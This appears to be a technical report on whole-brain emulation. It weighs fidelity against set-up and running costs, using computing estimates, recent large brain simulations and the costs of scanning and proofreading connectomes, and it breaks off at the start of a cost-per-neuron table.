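# Whole-brain emulation: how fidelity trades against cost, and how early emulations might improve

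## What a brain emulation is, and what fidelity and cost mean

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. People also call it an upload, and the economist Robin Hanson shortens it to "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human or mouse brain. Anyone forecasting the technology has to ask whether the first human emulations would be poor copies that later work improves, or good copies that are very expensive at first and then get cheaper.

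*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, divides the work into three stages. The first is scanning, in which technicians would most likely preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph every slice through a microscope, destroying the brain. The second is interpretation, in which software traces each cell from slice to slice, finds the contacts between cells and estimates how each cell and contact responds to signals. The third is running the model. A computer uses the resulting database to calculate, moment by moment, how every part changes in response to its neighbours, while a simulated body and surroundings let the emulation perceive and act.

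Emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of how thought works. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares it to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program, if they understand the language it uses. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of its small units, and Hanson asks only for a "good enough" model of each. Sandberg and Bostrom broadly agree, but add that researchers would still need some understanding of the larger system to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

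A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when those signals push its voltage past a threshold. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Synapses differ in strength, and changes in their strength are a large part of how brains learn. Ion channels are pores in a neuron's outer membrane that let charged atoms through, and their types and numbers determine how readily the neuron fires. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond.

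### Emulation, simulation and fidelity

A program can imitate a person without containing anything like that person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore separate simulation, which matches a system's outward results, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results. Their formal version describes a system by its state x(t) at time t, a rule f that turns the present state and the inputs I into the next state, and a rule g that turns states into outputs O:

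x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if each state of the first system can also be paired with exactly one state of the second so that F is the same rule as f.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that it has none. The diary contains too little information to specify the brain that produced it.

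No brain model could meet the formal definition exactly, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulation that meets this standard will do something the original might have done, though not exactly what it would have done.

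Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish how faithful an emulation is from whether a model qualifies as an emulation at all. This report calls that faithfulness fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation's activity and behaviour match those of the original brain. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define it similarly and propose measuring it with a large battery of tests, from the timing of spikes to language, dexterity and the recall of personal memories. They want the emulation to match the original rather than score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

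### Success levels and levels of detail

Fidelity comes in degrees, and Sandberg and Bostrom mark out the main stops along the way, beginning with two kinds of raw material.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects in a brain at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D image of a whole brain |
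| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, with an entry for each object in that brain |
| 3 | Functional emulation | A running model with a good range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning ability typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most memories and skills intact |
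| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a normally human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person |

The step from level 4 to level 5 matters most for the quality of a copy. A species-generic emulation (level 4) of a cellist would be recognisably human and could learn the cello, while an individual emulation (level 5) would already play it and remember her teacher. Sandberg and Bostrom largely leave aside levels 6a to 6c because they are hard to test and their relation to levels 4 and 5 is unclear. Level 6a is the one that matters for economic forecasts, and an emulation might reach it for some jobs without many of the original person's memories.

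A model's level of detail is the smallest kind of part it represents, which is separate from how well the model works. The roadmap has a second scale for level of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. Higher numbers mean smaller parts, and from level 5 to level 10, each level includes what the level above it in the table contains.

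| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
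| 5 | Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and signalling chemicals |
| 7 | Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they sit |
| 10 | Single molecules | Also the position and random behaviour of each molecule |
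| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models lower in this table require less understanding of the brain but more computation. A level 2 model takes little computing power to run, but its builder has to know what each region computes, which nobody does. Near the bottom, the physics is familiar, but the amount of computation needed is impossible. The data also change, from a small amount of very complicated information to a vast amount of simple information about which molecule is where.

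In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, but that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once researchers understood the basics. The group was small and the poll is nearly twenty years old, so the numbers deserve little weight. Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest that the first emulations may have to include parts that later ones can leave out, because nobody will yet know which parts are dispensable. Emulations can therefore become cheaper without becoming worse if their makers learn what to omit.

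A brain emulation can work without simulating individual atoms only if the brain has scale separation, which means that a modeller can replace the processes below some size with a simple summary without changing what happens above it. Computers have this property, since one can follow a computer's logic without tracking the currents in its chips.

Extra detail raises fidelity only when someone has the measurements to fill it in, so fidelity doesn't necessarily rise from the top of the second table to the bottom. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 model from Fudan University in China that represented all 86 billion neurons of a human brain and ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed. The team had no wiring map, so they extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, which is far too coarse to show a single cell. They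 gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. If a successor project split every one of those neurons into a thousand pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels, the model would be much more detailed and much more expensive. But its connections would still be guesses, so it would hold none of the team member's memories, and it might not even produce a normal waking state.

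### Set-up cost and running cost

"The cost of an emulation" also covers two things. Set-up cost is the one-time spending on research, scanning a brain and building its model. Running cost is the spending on computing for each hour the emulation runs. Running costs need to be compared at the same speed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects hardware cost to be roughly proportional to speed over a wide range, so an emulation that thinks ten times as fast as a person would cost about ten times as much per hour as one at human speed, and would do ten hours of thinking in that time.

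The whole field pays part of the set-up cost once, and the rest recurs with every new brain. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, a 2026 forum post written with the help of an AI model, argues that working out the rules by which neurons respond and change is mostly a one-time cost, because people differ mainly in their wiring and much less in those rules. This is only a judgement, though a reasonable one. Scanning is a recurring cost because each person's wiring is different.

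Different people pay for developing, scanning and running emulations. Sales of ordinary computers already fund progress in hardware. Microscopy and neuron modelling depend on research budgets and niche uses, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that some steps, such as automatically identifying synapses and cell types in images, have few backers outside brain emulation. Hanson expects investors to pay for scanning a particular person once emulations can earn wages. He also imagines loans that let a new copy buy its own hardware and repay the price out of its earnings. Either the emulation or whoever wants its work pays to run it. Linssen and Koene picture competing operators who sell hosting in several tiers of quality, with the better tiers too expensive for many.

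Copying changes the balance between the two kinds of cost. Once a model exists, Hanson notes, loading it into blank hardware produces a second emulation with the same memories and habits, and nobody has to scan anything again. Each copy therefore carries only a share of the set-up cost:

cost per hour = running cost per hour + set-up cost ÷ (number of copies × hours each copy runs)

Suppose, for illustration, that an emulation costs $10 billion to set up, and that each copy costs $20,000 an hour to run and works for 10,000 hours. A single copy would cost $1,020,000 an hour, nearly all of it set-up. With a thousand copies sharing the set-up cost, each would cost $21,000 an hour, nearly all of it running cost. Copies can share the cost of training too. Hanson told Gizmodo that when people can make em computers quickly, the wage for a job should fall to the rent on the hardware, plus the cost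 of training an em for that job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. So a large set-up cost can delay the first emulation by decades but hardly affect the price of emulated labour afterwards, provided the copies are good enough to be worth making.

### Two ways the technology could arrive

On the rising-fidelity path, the first human emulations are imperfect copies, with gaps or distortions in memory, mood or ability. Later copies are better because scans and models have improved.

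On the constant-fidelity path, the first human emulations are good copies, but they cost so much that few can run. Later ones are equally good and cheaper.

Either path would start with some failed attempts, so the dispute is about how long that period lasts and whether anyone uses the flawed emulations it produces. On the rising-fidelity path, years pass between the first human emulation at success level 3 or 4 and the first at level 5. On the constant-fidelity path, that gap is short, but the price takes a long time to fall.

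Forecasters should care which it is, partly because the two would give different amounts of warning. Years of confused or forgetful human emulations would be hard to miss. Without them, the last public signs before a competent human emulation might be an emulated mouse and an estimate of the computing bill. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, argues that emulation could be a rare case of an abrupt jump in technology, because its makers would be copying a finished design from nature. She compares this to picking the lock on a store of someone else's advanced machinery, where better lockpicks yield nothing until the door opens. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano replies that there is a continuum between copying a brain and learning from it, so partial knowledge could feed into other technology well before emulations become cheap. He too thought a big jump unusually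 likely here. Both offer only informal reasoning, but the exchange suggests that the amount of warning depends on whether a half-finished emulation is useful.

The price of the first good emulations matters as much. An emulation that costs $20,000 an hour does not threaten a lawyer's job, and if good copies start out at such a price, governments and workers can watch it fall and see roughly when it will reach ordinary wages. On the rising-fidelity path, they would get no such warning. Computers may keep getting cheaper while researchers are still correcting faults, and then the first really good copy could run in large numbers almost at once. Hanson expects political delay to make the eventual transition more sudden for the same reason, since the supporting technologies would have matured in the meantime.

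Low fidelity could also harm the emulated people. Hanson expects that most "proto-uploads", models that fall just short and get something like the hormonal control of emotion wrong, would go mad or attempt suicide. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulation could leave people impaired or create mental disorders that do not occur in nature. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions other possible results, including copies that are humanlike without being anyone in particular and copies that can do some human tasks but are alien in every other respect. If fidelity rises slowly, many such beings could exist before good copies do, and some of them would have been volunteers who gave up a working brain for the scan.

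## How the level of detail sets the cost of running an emulation

The cost of detail helps determine whether flawed emulations are widely used, because people would have little reason to run a crude emulation if a detailed one cost no more. That cost depends mainly on how much computing speed and memory the emulation needs. Engineers measure computing speed in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs per second. Memory matters because the machine must keep the current state of every part of the model where its processors can reach it quickly.

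### The roadmap's estimates, step by step

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the arithmetic by multiplying three numbers:

FLOPS = number of parts × operations per part per time step × time steps per second

A time step is the interval at which the program recalculates the model. In a spiking model, each neuron is a simple unit that sums its inputs and fires when the sum passes a threshold. Nearly all the computation is for the synapses, which outnumber the neurons ten thousand to one in the roadmap's figures. With 10^15 synapses, 10 operations per synapse at each step, and 1,000 steps per second, the model requires 10^19 FLOPS, although Sandberg and Bostrom give 10^18.

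A compartment model divides each neuron into many small pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels. The number of pieces depends on how quickly a voltage fades as it spreads along a branch. Modellers usually make the pieces short enough that neighbours differ by only about 5%. On long, unbranched stretches this allows pieces of 100 to 200 micrometres, but dense branching forces them down to 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom settle on roughly one compartment per synapse, which makes 10^15 for the brain. At 1,000 operations per compartment per step and 10,000 steps per second, the total is 10^22 FLOPS. (Their table gives the 1,000 operations as a figure per millisecond, and on that reading the total would be 10^21.)

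The next level down adds metabolites, the small molecules of the cell's chemistry. The roadmap's model at this level has 10^16 compartments with about 100 concentrations in each, so the computer has 10^18 quantities to update at every step. At the same 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 steps per second, that comes to 10^25 FLOPS.

The memory an emulation needs is the number of items it stores multiplied by the bytes each one takes. In the spiking model, each synapse takes 4 bytes for its connection and 4 for its state, so 10^15 synapses need 8,000 terabytes. In the compartment model, 10^15 compartments with ten one-byte variables each need 10,000 terabytes.

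| Level of detail | Quantities to update | Steps per second | FLOPS | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Analog network population | 10^13 connections | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^15 synapses | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^19 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
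| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^21 states and locations | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

A compartment model of a brain needs ten thousand times as much arithmetic as a spiking model, but only a quarter more memory. A computer that can hold the spiking model can therefore almost hold the compartment model, but would run it extremely slowly.

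The table leaves out the emulation's simulated body and surroundings, which add little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOPS and a detailed body about a hundred trillion. Together, that is less than a thousandth of what the spiking model needs.

### What the estimates cost today

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated computer prices to guess when $1 million would buy enough arithmetic for each level of detail. For a spiking model, they got 2019 from the trend in supercomputers and 2042 from the slower trend in ordinary computers. For a compartment model, they got 2033 and 2068. The faster trend did not hold. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOPS, and Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a leading machine. The slower trend has been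 more accurate. It implied that $1 billion would be enough for a spiking model in 2023, which is about when supercomputers of roughly that price reached the required 10^18 FLOPS. For a compartment model on the same budget, it implies 2049.

LineShine, in Shenzhen, is one of the largest machines of 2026. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 22,680 linked computers, or nodes, whose combined specifications come to about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOPS and 13,000 terabytes of memory. By these figures, LineShine has enough memory to hold the roadmap's compartment model of a human brain, but running the model at natural speed would take the computing power of about 3,700 such machines.

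Companies that train AI models have more computing power than this, though at lower numerical precision. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical performance of xAI's Colossus cluster, which has 100,000 Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs), at 10^20 FLOPS, or 10^15 per GPU. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table below assumes a rent of $2 per GPU per hour, a round number chosen for illustration, and every cost in the last column scales with it. Whoever runs the emulation must rent enough GPUs for both its computation and its memory, so the cost depends on whichever requires more GPUs.

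| Model, at natural speed | GPUs for arithmetic | GPUs for memory | Cost per emulated hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, 10^15 synapses | 1,000 | 100,000 | $200,000 |
| Spiking, 10^14 synapses | 1,000 | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| Compartments with ion channels | 10 million | 125,000 | $20 million |
| Compartments with metabolites | 10 billion | 12.5 million | $20 billion |

The second row uses a lower synapse count because the roadmap's is probably too high. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a sample of human cortex, about one cubic millimetre, in which software found 150 million synapses. At that density, the whole brain, at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would have a little under 2 × 10^14. Feng and colleagues use 10^14 for their model. The total is still uncertain, because the sample came from one patient's temporal cortex and density varies across the brain. But the lower count cuts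 the memory requirement tenfold. It also makes the roadmap's arithmetic consistent, since 10^14 synapses times 10 operations times 1,000 steps is 10^18.

An organisation that owned its hardware could pay much less than the rent assumed in the table. El Capitan, a supercomputer with 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, cost $600 million. Spread over five years of constant use, that is about $14,000 an hour before electricity and staff. At that rate, 8,000 terabytes would cost about $20,000 an hour, a tenth of the figure in the first row.

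Zanichelli and colleagues made new estimates from two reference models. The simple one has integrate-and-fire neurons, each described by a single voltage, and synapses of fixed strength. The other gives every neuron five compartments with ion channels, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. The report's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a human brain would need 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory and about 10^19 FLOPS. At $2 per GPU-hour, memory would again determine the price, at $25,000 to $75,000 per emulated hour. A mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes and up to 10^16 FLOPS, which 13 to 25 GPUs could supply for about $50 an hour or less. Computing cost therefore isn't what prevents researchers from emulating a mouse brain at this level of detail.

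Neither reference model behind these estimates includes the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation without any synaptic change would be severely confused and unable to remember anything new. Both models also omit neuromodulators and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. A usable emulation would therefore cost more to run than the reference models, but nobody can yet estimate well how much more.

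Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that arithmetic would be a bigger obstacle than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues now find the reverse for mammalian brains, because chips have improved unevenly. Every two years over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by a factor of 1.4. El Capitan has about 42,000 times the arithmetic speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading machine of 2004, but only 540 times the memory. Forecasts based only on FLOPS per dollar will therefore predict that emulations become cheap sooner than they will.

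### Settings that trade accuracy for computing

Within any one level of detail, the people who build an emulation can still change its cost a great deal.

The choice of neuron model alone can change the amount of computation a hundredfold. In a comparison by Eugene Izhikevich that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, an integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5 operations per simulated millisecond and can show 3 of the features found in real neurons' firing. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the currents through ion channels, takes 1,200 operations and shows 19. Izhikevich's own simplified model takes 13 operations and shows 21. It imitates the firing without representing the ion channels, so measurements of a neuron's channels would not directly supply its parameters. It also needs more computation if the modeller wants precision. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the model behaves differently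 at different time steps, and that an accurate run can take hundreds or thousands of operations per simulated millisecond.

Cutting the number of compartments saves even more computation. Detailed reconstructions divide a neuron into thousands of pieces. Linssen and Koene describe methods that merge these pieces while preserving the neuron's response to its inputs, with errors that grow gradually as the count falls. They also point out that there is no accepted rule for how many compartments are enough. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers think two to five will do in many situations. Going from 10,000 compartments per neuron to five would reduce the roadmap's estimate from 10^22 to 5 × 10^18 FLOPS, before counting any separate work for synapses. This one assumption could account for most of the gap between the 2008 estimate for a compartment model and the 2025 figure for a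 human brain. The main risk is that a model with few compartments may miss some of the local electrical spikes that can arise in dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs.

A shorter time step follows the brain's continuous changes more closely, but Linssen and Koene explain that halving the step typically doubles the computation. If the step is too long, rounding each spike to the nearest step can destroy patterns that depend on exact timing. The roadmap's spiking model uses a step of one millisecond, while simulations now typically use 0.1 milliseconds. Switching to the shorter step would require ten times as much arithmetic but no more memory.

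Numerical precision affects both. Scientific software commonly stores each number in 64 bits, but Linssen and Koene cite brain models that use between one and eight. With 10^14 synapses, each extra byte per synapse adds 100 terabytes, which in the worked example means 1,250 more GPUs and another $2,500 an hour.

Programmers can also avoid updating parts of the model where nothing is happening. In an event-driven simulation, the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives there. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would cut the arithmetic for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude. If each neuron fires once a second and each arriving spike takes 10 operations, the work for 10^14 synapses falls from 10^18 FLOPS to 10^15, which a single GPU can perform. The reduction is smaller when neurons fire often, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because their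 voltages never stop changing.

An event-driven program doesn't reduce the memory needed, though, so the spiking model in the example would still need its 10,000 GPUs. Hardware with a lot of memory and little capacity for arithmetic would help. Some "neuromorphic" chips, which imitate the layout of neural circuits, are closer to this. Intel's Hala Point system, which Zanichelli and colleagues mention, has room for 128 billion synapses, so about 800 of these systems could hold 10^14.

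Each of these settings affects accuracy, and Linssen and Koene warn that errors too small to notice separately could matter in combination. Nobody yet knows whether doubling the number of compartments or halving the time step would improve an emulation's fidelity more.

### Slow emulations as an alternative to crude ones

An emulator who cannot afford enough arithmetic does not have to give up detail. They can run the detailed model slowly.

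In the worked example, the compartment model needs 10 million GPUs to run at natural speed but only 125,000 to fit in memory. On 125,000 GPUs, it would run at one-eightieth of natural speed, and renting them would cost $250,000 per hour. An emulated hour would take 80 hours to compute and cost $20 million, the same as at natural speed. But a ten-minute conversation would take about 13 hours and cost $3.3 million, which a large research project could afford. The roadmap's spiking model, with 10^15 synapses, needs 100,000 GPUs just for its memory. So a laboratory that could run the spiking model at natural speed would need only a quarter more hardware to run the far more detailed compartment model slowly.

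Slowing an emulation down helps only while arithmetic is the limiting factor. It doesn't help with a spiking model that already has far more processors than it needs, because whoever runs it must rent the same memory for longer.

Adding hardware speeds up an emulation at a nearly constant cost per emulated hour, up to a point. Feng and colleagues ran their human-scale model on 4,608 nodes and then on 18,432, and got 94% of the ideal fourfold speedup. With a model half that size, efficiency fell to 71% on the largest machine, because the processors had too little work to keep them busy while messages travelled between them. These results fit well with Hanson's assumption that cost is proportional to speed, until communication between processors limits the speedup.

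Slowness makes an emulation less useful. At one-eightieth of natural speed, testing whether the emulation could learn a skill over a month would take more than six years. Even at LineShine's theoretical peak, simulating one day of a compartment model would take ten years on the roadmap's figures. An emulation that slow could show that the method works but could not hold a job. Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless expect early emulations to run close to natural speed. They argue that most brain simulations are slow only because researchers choose models to fill whatever machine they have. That reasoning fits research on patches of cortex, where researchers can always pick a smaller patch, but not the emulation of a whole human brain, whose size is fixed.

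### What the largest simulations have achieved

Researchers have been running brain-sized models for two decades, with very different compromises.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Level of detail | Machine and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | 10^15 | Simple spiking neurons | 27 processors; 4.2 million times slower than life |
| Cortex model on Blue Gene, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | Six compartments per neuron | Up to 8,192 processors; about 5,900 times slower |
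| Human-scale cerebellum on the K computer, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Spiking | 82,944 nodes; 578 times slower |
| Fudan University human brain model, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Spiking | 14,012 GPUs; 65 to 119 times slower |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartments with ion channels | 145,728 nodes; about 32 times slower |
| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Spiking | 18,432 nodes; 2.4 × 10^16 FLOPS |

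The speed of the Fudan model depended on how often its neurons fired. At the same assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a high price for cards with only 16 gigabytes of memory each, one simulated hour would have cost between $1.8 million and $3.3 million. That is roughly a hundred times the $20,000 in the worked example, even though the Fudan model had half as many synapses. The example assumes that a machine can run the model in real time if it has enough memory to hold it, but existing systems are far slower.

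The simulation by Feng and colleagues sustained about 1% of the theoretical peak performance of the nodes it used, in large part because of communication. They report that the messages carrying spikes between processors averaged 357 bytes, while network links approach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Better software and networks could recover some of the other 99%, which would make emulations cheaper without changing the model.

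The mouse-cortex run is the most detailed of the recent ones. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) describes a model of 86 connected brain regions that follows electrical signals along the branches of each neuron. Neulite, the project that wrote the simulator, says the neurons are "perisomatic", which means they have active ion channels around the cell body. Their branches are modeled as passive cables, so the simulation leaves out the local spikes that real dendrites produce. The speed in the table comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), so it is less certain than the other figures.

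If that speed is right, the run gives an independent check on the roadmap. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated performance of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOPS for it. Running the same simulation at natural speed, 32 times faster, would take about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOPS, or 9 million operations per second for each synapse. At that rate, emulating a human brain with 10^14 synapses would take about 10^21 FLOPS. Scaling by neurons instead gives about twice as much. Both results are at the low end of the range that Sandberg and Bostrom's figures imply for a compartment model, 10^21 to 10^22 FLOPS. The agreement is encouraging but only rough, because the neurons simulated on Fugaku were simpler than those in the roadmap.

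None of these simulations emulates a particular person, and their size is a poor guide to their fidelity. Izhikevich's 2005 model had more synapses than any of the later ones. He fitted it onto 27 processors by generating the connections whenever the program needed them instead of storing them. Feng and colleagues use a modern version of this method, which cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount in one test. It works because they draw the synapses at random from a statistical distribution, so the computer can recreate the same ones from a short seed number. A particular person's synapses don't follow such a formula, so an emulator would have to store each one as measured and update it as the person learned.

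CerebroSim's wiring comes from MRI scans, like the Fudan model's, and its cortex is divided into 18,432 blocks of nearly 900,000 neurons each. Its synapses never change strength, because the team judged that there was too little biological evidence to set learning rules for a whole brain. Feng and colleagues plot the firing of 5,638 neurons in a healthy version of the model and an epileptic one. The healthy version fires more steadily, as it should, but almost every healthy brain has a steady background rhythm, so this does little to distinguish one healthy brain from another.

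The Fudan team compared their model with a real brain more directly, and its simulated blood-flow signals correlated with a person's scans at 0.75 across the cortex. Those signals average over enormous numbers of neurons, so many different wirings could match the scans equally well, and adding processors would not narrow them down. The Allen Institute in Seattle, whose scientists co-led the mouse-cortex run, wrote in May 2026 that a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre to itself. It added that even with vastly more computing, scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release.

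## What scanning a brain costs and which errors it leaves

Researchers have had to guess the wiring in the largest brain simulations because nobody has mapped every synapse in a human brain, or even a mouse brain. They have finished connectomes, which are maps of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them, only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. After technicians scan a brain and software traces its neurons, people must correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading. Later researchers can use stored images to repair some of the errors made during this process, but others are permanent.

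### Preserving, cutting and photographing the tissue

Technicians first pump chemicals through the brain to fix its structure in place. For electron microscopy, they then stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes visible. Where the stain is uneven, software may fail to separate neighbouring cells. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) reports that laboratories can now stain a whole mouse brain consistently. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so technicians would have to divide it into slabs. Zanichelli and colleagues note that cutting clean slabs about a millimetre thick gets harder as brains get bigger.

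An electron microscope needs far thinner slices, usually 30 to 40 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's spikes to other cells, are only about 50 nanometres wide. Slices can warp, fold or tear, and losing one leaves a gap in every axon that ran through it. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 automatic slicing machines could cut up a mouse brain in under two days but would need more than 11 years for a human brain.

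Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an advanced electron microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million, plus about as much again for three to five years of maintenance. One laboratory took 21 million images of a fruit fly's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), and a mouse brain is thousands of times larger.

Expansion microscopy replaces the electron microscope with a much cheaper light microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly, making details large enough for a light microscope to resolve. Expanding a human brain 24-fold in each direction would make it over 3.5 metres long and increase its volume nearly 14,000 times. Technicians would have to cut it up, but Collins and colleagues say there is no proper method yet for cutting tissue before or after such expansion.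 The gel can also tear or stretch unevenly, which distorts the wiring.

Collins and colleagues compare how quickly $100 million of electron or light-sheet microscopes could image a brain. Two hundred of the fastest electron microscopes would take about eight months for a mouse brain and 1,667 years for a human brain. The same money would buy 333 light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin plane of expanded tissue at a time. They would take five days for the mouse and 34 years for the human. Imaging a human brain in five years would require about 67,000 electron microscopes ($33 billion) or 2,300 light-sheet microscopes ($0.7 billion), before maintenance and staff. The light-sheet figures are hypothetical because they combine one team's microscope with a greater tissue expansion than that team used, and nobody has yet traced a large volume that way.

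### How tracing goes wrong

Tracing software can make two kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into several pieces, so it loses every synapse on the pieces that come off. A merge error joins parts of different neurons, so one neuron gains connections that belong to another. A single mistake can do a lot of damage because it can attach an entire branch to the wrong cell, as *Automatic and accurate reconstruction of long-range axonal projections* points out.

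Long axons are the hardest part. If the software makes a mistake with probability p each time it follows an axon from one image to the next, its chance of following the axon correctly through n images is:

chance of no mistake = (1 − p)^n

Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a one-millimetre axon, which at 20 nanometres per image runs through 50,000 images. If the software made one mistake per million steps from one image to the next, it would trace 95% of one-millimetre axons without error, but only 61% of one-centimetre axons and fewer than 1% of ten-centimetre axons. Real mistakes cluster where slices are damaged, so these percentages are only a rough guide, but they show why a human brain, with its longer axons, needs more accurate software than a mouse brain does.

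It also explains why proofreaders spend most of their time on axons. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* reports that proofreaders could check all of a cell's dendrites in about ten minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that correcting the local part of a pyramidal neuron's axon takes about 40 hours, which costs $400 per neuron at $10 an hour. Pyramidal neurons are the most common type in the cortex and among the hardest to trace.

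Proofread maps still contain errors. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs on a neuron's dendrites. The study of visual cortex cites estimates that the software leaves 10 to 15% of spine heads detached from their neurons. The proofreaders did not try to fix them all, so synapses on the detached heads can be missing from the map. People also overlook synapses when they trace by hand. *Quantitative neuroanatomy for connectomics in Drosophila*, a study of fly neurons, found that a second, systematic pass through each neuron quickly revealed these omissions.

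How complete a map becomes depends largely on how much a team spends on it. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that people and software had made 1,046,656 corrections to the MICrONS map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex by September 2024. Even so, Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders have finished only about 1,700 of its roughly 100,000 neurons, and about 100 of the 16,000 in the cubic millimetre of human cortex. The teams proofread the neurons that their studies need and leave the software's errors in the others.

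Proofreading a brain map brings smaller gains as the map improves. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software trained on past corrections to a map of a male fruit fly's nervous system. By picking out the most useful corrections, the software could have achieved 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure for 20% of the cost. In a second test, it attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, a job that would have taken one person four years. This raised the share of connections captured in the map by only 1.3 percentage points.

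### The price per neuron

The estimated cost of a connectome has fallen by a factor of about 10,000 since the first estimate. The table shows each estimate as a price per neuron, using 70 million neurons for a mouse, and then as a price for the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

| Map | Total cost | Cost per neuron | Human brain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
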